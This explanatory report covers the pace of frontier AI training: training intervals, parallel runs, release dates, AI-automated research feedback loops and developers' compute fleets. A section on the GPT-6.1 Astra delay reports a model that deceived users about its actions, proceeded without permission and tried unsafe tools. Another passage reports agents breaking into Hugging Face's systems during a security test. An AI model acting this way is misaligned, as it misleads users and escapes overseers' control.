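A developer could also train new generations more often by making each step smaller. If its computing grows fourfold a year, it could train a model with 1.5 times the compute of the last one every three and a half months. But it would use much more of its computing on models it soon replaces. In a long series of runs, each using $g$ times the compute of the one before, the newest run uses $1 - 1/g$ of the total. That is 90% with tenfold steps, 67% with threefold steps and only 33% with steps of 1.5. A small step is also hard to notice. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of −0.1 from the earlier example,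 1.5 times the compute brings the loss only 4% closer to its floor, and a month of further post-training may well help more.

The interval will lengthen if capacity grows more slowly. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) projects that the largest pretraining runs will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, from 1.3e27 to 2e28 FLOP, and then only 11-fold by 2031. At these rates, a tenfold increase would take 1.7 years until 2028 and 2.9 years after that. Nesov also expects developers to run short of new training text, leaving a 2028 model with less than a quarter of the data it could use. In that case, a tenfold larger run would improve models less than it used to.

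### What parallel runs are good for

Parallel runs let a developer offer several models at once. GPT-6.2, for example, came out as two models, Astra for the hardest work and Sol for everyday use. Sol scored within half a point of Astra on a test of modifying existing software, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Developers also train specialized models for tasks such as programming or making images.

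Another use is to hedge against a bad design. Epoch AI thinks the disappointing GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, but OpenAI could fall back on its work with smaller models. A company that had put all its resources into the larger model would have had to wait longer for its next generation.

Hedging with several runs works best when the designs are likely to fail for different reasons. If each design has a 70% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, a second run raises the chance that at least one works to 91%, and a third raises it to 97%. If all three rely on the same flawed data, the extra runs barely raise that chance.

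A developer can also train many similar models and keep the best, but the gain is surprisingly small. If each model's quality varies randomly around the same average, following a normal distribution, the best of two is expected to be 0.6 standard deviations above average, the best of 20 to be 1.9 above and the best of 200 only 2.7 above.

The standard deviation may be small. Reflection's repeated runs could differ by 5% in compute efficiency. If that is the standard deviation, the best of 20 identical runs would be as good as an average run with about 9% more compute, and the best of 200 would be as good as one with about 14% more. A developer that could combine the compute from all 20 runs would have 20 times as much for one model.

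Results vary more between designs than between repeats of the same design, so choosing among designs is worth more than choosing among repeats. But the developer can do most of that choosing on small models. Trying 20 designs at a hundredth of full size costs a fifth as much as one full-size run. The best design at small size may not be the best at full size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some methods depend heavily on scale, so there is a case for training two or three finalists at a larger size, but very little for training all 20.

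In April 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that his AI company, SpaceXAI, was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, and added that there was "some catching up to do." Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces the unusually detailed post, which lists Imagine V2, two models with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion.

The seven runs probably used very different amounts of computing. The compute-optimal amount of training data grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so compute rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. If SpaceXAI followed this rule and the models had similar designs, the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 70% of the computing for the six models with stated sizes, the 6-trillion one about 25%, and the other four about 5% between them. The number of runs is a poor guide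 to how SpaceXAI was using the site.

xAI's parallel training runs didn't produce new models as quickly as Musk had planned. At the beginning of May, according to MindStudio's *xAI Is Training 7 Models Right Now* (2026), the company planned to release Grok 4.4 in two to three weeks, Grok 4.5 in four to five, and Grok 5, in the two largest sizes, last. Grok 4.5 had come out by August 10, but xAI had originally planned it for early June.

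Musk's company also had more computing than it could use. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), it handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic for that reason, and important staff kept leaving. By that account, Anthropic and OpenAI were setting the pace of the industry, although Musk's company had built two of the largest data centers in the world. In the simple model above, research seems to have been the slowest part for Musk's company.

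### Release dates since GPT-4

Developers release models much more often than they used to. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists the release dates of 67 major text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average time between releases has fallen quickly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
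| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Google's gap also shrank at first but widened again in 2026. For all seven developers together, the gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to eight days in the first half of 2026, partly because more companies were releasing models.

Segreto attributes part of the speed-up to developers publishing smaller updates along the way instead of saving their improvements for one big release, a change they can make only once. Competition also affects release dates. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model.

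Most of these releases were updates. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 followed in April, and The Next Web calls it the first model since GPT-4.5 that OpenAI had pretrained from scratch. Nesov thinks GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1, which came out over 18 months, were all based on a single pretraining run from around the beginning of 2024.

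Two releases with different names can be the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group. The company says they are the same model with different safeguards.

OpenAI's larger pretraining runs came much less often than its releases. The next table compares the actual intervals with those the formula gives, assuming capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, and the others are the estimates used earlier.

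| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Step | Actual interval | Interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4e26 | 19-fold | 23 months | 30 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1e27 | 2.5-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.6e27 | 1.6-fold | 4 months | 5 months |

The formula works well over the whole period. It gives 44 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and the actual time was just under 42. Training compute grew about 76-fold in that time, or 3.5-fold a year. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute estimates for the last two models were inferred from numbers of chips.

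The formula is less accurate for single steps. GPT-4.5 came seven months earlier than the formula predicts, possibly because OpenAI gave it a larger share of its chips or trained it for longer. GPT-5.5 came five months late, after OpenAI had spent a year concentrating on post-training. A developer can release another generation quickly when the step is small and the runs nearly overlap, as with Astra, which came four months after GPT-5.5.

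There is less evidence for the other two companies. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably used no more than four times as much pretraining compute for Mythos 5 as for Claude Opus 4. A fourfold increase would take 14 months at 3.3-fold growth a year, and Mythos 5 came out a little less than 13 months after Opus 4. The formula would give a shorter interval for a smaller increase.

Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Each whole version number took about a year up to Gemini 3, and the latest took ten months. Google hasn't published the size of these training runs. If its computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, ten months would allow a run about 2.7 times as large, far below the hundredfold increase that a whole version number once meant at OpenAI.

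### The GPT-6.1 Astra delay

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained. The model was due in October, weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so it was probably an update rather than a new generation. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons.

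GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission. It didn't always tell users the truth about what it had done, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. Astra gave up less often than earlier models, but it didn't meet OpenAI's safety standard.

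OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Mynavi News. Users therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had planned.

GPT-6.1 Astra had already finished training when it failed the tests, so more chips wouldn't have avoided the delay. OpenAI still had to find a better way to train the next model, then test that one too. Extra chips could have helped it try several corrections at once, but a second copy trained in parallel by the same methods would probably have had the same faults. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares that model with its successor.

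OpenAI had already held back training that summer for reasons other than a lack of chips. In July, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

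Some safety measures require more compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A developer with more chips can supply this more easily, but its engineers still need time to build the secure systems and its researchers to interpret the tests.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements have slowed its releases. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such delays don't necessarily lengthen the interval between later generations. In the example with full overlap, the run and its testing took eight months, and supplying the computing took 12. A seven-week delay would make one model late, but testing would have to take more than four extra months in every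 generation to lengthen the interval.

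## How AI that does AI research would change the pace

Better training methods shorten the interval between model generations, and AI models now do part of the research that produces those methods. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model helps researchers find better methods, and those methods produce a still better model on the same chips. In principle, the loop could speed up progress even if computing capacity didn't grow.

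The interval formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a developer's capacity grows fourfold each year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows tenfold every 11 months. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency improvements, methods would become nine times as efficient each year, and a tenfold increase would take less than eight months. At ten times the pace, it would take just over two months. Many frontier training runs last longer than that, so training could become the slowest part.

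Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. "Software" means everything except the chips, including training methods, model design and data. The ratio of the two growth rates, usually called $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

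Once AI does all the research, every gain in efficiency also increases the amount of research the same chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if $r$ is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months, and they conclude that $r$ is probably above 1. They call AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips a "software intelligence explosion".

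### The time needed to retrain

A better training method usually helps only after a developer has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines how much this would slow the loop. (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI.)

Davidson starts with a simple theoretical argument that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In models of this kind, the number of doublings is $r/(r-1)$, so five doublings correspond to an $r$ of 1.25.

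With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a model with it. For the cycle to take half as long, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time, because the developer can use it to train an equally capable model, rather than a better one, with half the compute.

The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining matters more if the loop is strong. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the doublings needed to two.

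Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which gave a much larger delay. Both start when AI has just taken over all AI research, after a training run of 1e29 FLOP that lasted 100 days. Software then improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the model without retraining, all the computing power goes into research, and every discovery takes effect at once. The model with retraining splits the computing power equally between research and training the AI further.

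Progress with retraining starts slowly. In the first 60 days, half of the computing adds only 0.3e29 FLOP to the original 1e29. Better methods make this extra training about twice as effective on average, so the total rises to 1.6e29 effective FLOP. Growth then speeds up because more capable AI finds better methods faster, and the total reaches 2.5e29 after 100 days and 1.3e30 after 200 days.

The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities become infinite in the spreadsheets. Real capabilities would reach some other limit first, but the figures are useful for comparing the two models.

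| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The time is finite because each set of doublings takes half as long as the set before. If efficiency initially doubles every $d$ months and the pace doubles every $N$ doublings, the total time without retraining is

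$T = \int_0^\infty d \cdot 2^{-n/N}\,dn = dN/\ln 2 \approx 1.44\,dN$

For the row with three doublings, Davidson assumes that $d$ is 1.2 months, so the formula gives 5.2 months, close to the five in the table. The last row makes a second extreme assumption, that efficiency initially doubles every two weeks.

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the process a little over three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The theoretical version gives a much smaller delay because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as software progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast, a run that once took 100 days would take about 10. In the spreadsheets, runs still take 100 or 30 days when progress is ten times as fast. Davidson considers the spreadsheets more realistic if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theoretical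 version if it does so gradually.

So far, frontier runs have been getting longer, and a 10-day run may not be possible because training steps must be done in sequence. A threefold delay therefore fits current practice better than a 20% delay.

But both versions leave out improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as better post-training and cheaper ways to run a finished model. Davidson notes that these could allow very fast progress. They have also become more important since 2025, as OpenAI's updates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 show.

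Other assumptions make the spreadsheets' projections too fast. One is that a developer can keep adding to the same model, although a new design might force it to start again. Another is that AI researchers become more productive in direct proportion to effective training compute. The spreadsheets also model research mainly as labor, with no separate limit on experiments.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

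A developer with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If most of them had to wait for chips, adding another million would hardly help. In Patel's podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu, a coauthor of *The longest training run*, makes a similar but broader point by comparing the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower grew enormously, but so did much else that the economy needed, from agriculture to finance.

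Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard formula, the pace of research $R$ depends on research labor $L$ and the computing available for experiments $C$:

$R = (0.5L^{\rho} + 0.5C^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$, where $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$

The table shows how much faster research would go with more labor and the same amount of computing power, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

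| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | 36× | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor (how easily one can replace the other) is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits the pace of research, however many AI researchers a developer has. If it is 1 or above, adding AI researchers can raise the pace without limit.

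Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that could easily replace researchers with computing should have responded by spending a growing share of its budget on computing.

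Two specifications gave opposite answers. The baseline treats all research compute alike and puts the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at about 2.6, so AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models of the day. Those models grew so fast that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive even as arithmetic became cheaper. This specification puts the elasticity close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

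The disagreement is similar to the one between the GPT-4-scale count and the current-frontier count. Developers can do far more tests than a few years ago if small ones are enough, but only about as many as before if tests have to be near the size of the final run. The truth is probably in between, since Reflection chose its methods on small models but OpenAI and others also do large trial runs. Data from four companies isn't enough to determine the exact mix of small and large tests.

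Eth and Davidson had already answered the general objection that computing will limit AI researchers. They argued that better methods have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as final runs, so a fixed number of chips can run more and more experiments. This is convincing for tests that only need to reach a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't help if a test needs a fixed number of FLOP to show whether a method works at scale.

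AI systems that do research could also get more out of each experiment by choosing more informative tests, finding bugs before a run starts and stopping failed runs early. Some efficiency gains have a clear limit. If experiments use 20% of the chips' peak speed, raising this to 40% doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, but a developer can't keep doubling utilization.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises a more serious problem. Some improvements work better in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In a software intelligence explosion, runs would hardly grow in size, so developers would lose part of this benefit. The essay suggests that methods might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve $r$, which the essay acknowledges could "very plausibly" block the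 explosion.

With Davidson's median estimate, $r$ would fall from 1.25 to about 0.6. AI could still make research much faster at first, but progress would then slow down. Progress would keep accelerating after the halving only if $r$ had been above 2, which means that fewer than two doublings of efficiency were enough to double the pace. That is at the high end of Davidson's range. This is a substantial concession from a group that considers an explosion likely.

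### Limits from data

Forethought's essay is mainly about whether AI would run out of suitable training data. Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a serious limit, because better software lets developers get the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Improving the quality of data could be harder. Developers now pay experts to write demonstrations, filter out poor text and turn real software projects into practice tasks. These methods all rely on knowledge people already have. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and computing. Forethought adds that much of the measured progress in training efficiency may come from better data. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend somewhat overestimate the pace.

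New methods also start out with little written about them. Today's models understand the transformer well partly because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, the next model would have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". A developer can make up for this loss by generating a large and varied set of examples or by finding ways to learn from fewer of them.

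Forethought expects both problems to slow the loop without stopping its acceleration, and would be surprised if data more than doubled the length of the process. It reasons that the problems would slow every stage by about the same proportion. If every stage takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before.

The argument fails if the handicap keeps growing, even by a modest amount. When the pace doubles every five doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last. If difficulties with data made each doubling about 15% harder than the one before, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but they are untested because nobody has experience with AI that surpasses humans at research.

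A lack of training data could also delay the start of the loop. Developers have plenty of data on programming but much less on choosing a promising research question. Forethought thinks developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research if skills learned on one kind of task don't carry over well to others.

### What AI agents can do in research

The best evidence on research skills comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

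The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

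Models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, which is rarely possible for a new research direction.

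AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a tougher test. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and they rarely changed course later. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of computing. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

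In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often agents finished tasks without help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

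These figures put the time horizon for OpenAI's real work at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR times generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast. This difference may explain much of the gap.

The gap is wider for reliable work. Naam calculates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with hours on METR's scale. An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks can still be very useful if a person checks the results, but it isn't ready to run a research program alone.

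People also still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

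### Signs that research is speeding up

METR found stronger signs of acceleration at Anthropic. Its report, published on November 5, 2026, followed 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

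METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarizes the argument. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

The acceleration has to be large to show up so clearly in the index. Suppose the index rises in step with effective compute, computing capacity grows fourfold a year, and methods improve threefold a year. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve about 36-fold a year to double the overall pace. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than three times as fast as before.

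METR cautions that the true acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

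There are other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

OpenAI's data show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, well short of a doubling, though the two figures cover different periods and models.

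Estimates of individual productivity are usually higher. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that programming agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

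If individual researchers really produce several times as much while the company advances only twice as fast, something else is limiting the company's progress. Obvious candidates are computing for experiments, review, testing and the choice of what to work on. According to the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no evidence that experiment compute or any other major input would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this assessment, which had changed several times during the study.

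### What this means for the value of parallel runs

The largest site can do 18 times as many runs of a fixed size as in August 2024. If a shortage of computing is all that holds research back, the extra experiments could make research up to 18 times as fast until improvements became harder to find. If computing and ideas matter equally and each can partly substitute for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), research would be about four times as fast. If a shortage of good ideas is what holds research back, the extra experiments would add very little.

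How much AI agents would speed up research also depends on the size of the experiments. Colossus 2 could run about 150,000 tests a month at 1e22 FLOP each, far more than people could design and interpret by hand. AI agents could use that capacity even if their judgment were mediocre, because each test takes little compute. But the same site can do only about 19 runs a month at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size, even at 8-bit precision. Choosing those runs well matters a lot, and judgment is the agents' greatest weakness.

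Large data centers would still be valuable if researchers could fully replace experiments, because AI agents that do research also run on chips. A developer could then move chips from testing ideas to producing them. So far, agents use a small share of the chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 50 H100s around the clock. A thousand such researchers would need 50,000, or about 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The actual number is probably lower, since list prices include a profit margin, but the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

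Researchers' preferences suggest that computing and labor both matter. In two separate hypothetical questions, OpenAI asked staff how much of their team's computing and how many of its people they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing and 40% of the people. Losing a given share of their computing would therefore hurt them somewhat more than losing the same share of their colleagues.

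OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other obstacles. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra-class models, and the computing allocated to those models' reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models into the free capacity and made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, though the ones they chose may have been less useful than the work they replaced. This matters for proposals to restrict which models may do research, because the computing freed by a restriction can go to other models.

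## Whether capacity lets a few developers dominate

Only a few companies have enough chips to train the largest models, but having the most chips hasn't kept any of them in the lead. Developers with far fewer chips usually match the leading models' abilities within a year, partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs.

### Five fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. A three-month training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size takes about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the last column of the table shows what share of its fleet each developer would have needed for one.

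| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Share of fleet for one such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 21% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 41% |

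All five could have done the run. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's fleet couldn't have finished it in three months, even using every chip it had. How the five rank by capacity is less certain, and Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had from the power of its data centers, using Nvidia's sales to infer which kinds they were. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's $16.3 billion computing bill and typical rental prices. That gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

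The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, compared with its own 1.9. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error because the source is a competitor. But a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible, because the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had about 470,000 by then, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

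Google and Meta are harder to assess because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were installed and working, and that Google DeepMind's research and products used 46% of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The 46% figure is partly guesswork, and the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Meta's estimate relies on a similar guess, that its AI laboratory uses about half of its chips and the rest are used to recommend posts and ads. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus sites.

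Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were still in storage or being installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were working if installation takes three months, which would give the five 38%. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were working and their share rises to half, but the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and companies running open-weight models.

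Their share is rising, however. The combined fleet grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

Epoch AI hasn't published a full set of fleet estimates for 2026. It estimated that SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after it rented out Colossus 1. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, so Anthropic may have caught up with OpenAI.

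### The argument for dominance

The argument that a few developers will dominate rests on a feedback loop. A few companies already have a large share of the world's AI computing, which lets them run more experiments and train larger models. Those models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April and May it signed deals for more chips with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

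Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after $t$ years $= 20\% \times (4/3)^t$

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The table also shows the share of each year's new chips that the two companies would need, assuming nobody retires old chips.

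| Year | Share of the world's computing at year's end | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The trend is unlikely to continue for five years. If it did, Google, Meta, every Chinese company and everyone else would be sharing 5% of the new chips by then, as the last column shows. Google and Meta have plenty of money and other uses for chips, so they would have little reason to stop buying.

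Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and expects the growth to run into limits. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leaders use most of the supply, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubles its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

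The result also depends heavily on the growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold. If each company's capacity grows in line with its spending, Anthropic's share of the world's capacity will double in a little over a year and a half, while OpenAI's will take almost five years to double.

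Even if OpenAI and Anthropic used a large share of the world's AI computing, they would also have less control than that share suggests, because they rent nearly all of their chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing, rents some of it to Anthropic and competes with both companies.

### Large fleets without a lasting lead

Meta and xAI did worse in 2025 than their capacity would predict, which suggests that capacity alone isn't enough. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, more than OpenAI used. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, on only 32,000 and never released it.

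xAI did use its capacity for a very large run. Grok 4 took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 147.4 and GPT-5 a score of 150.0. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference, so GPT-5 may not have been better, but eight times the compute clearly didn't buy xAI a lead.

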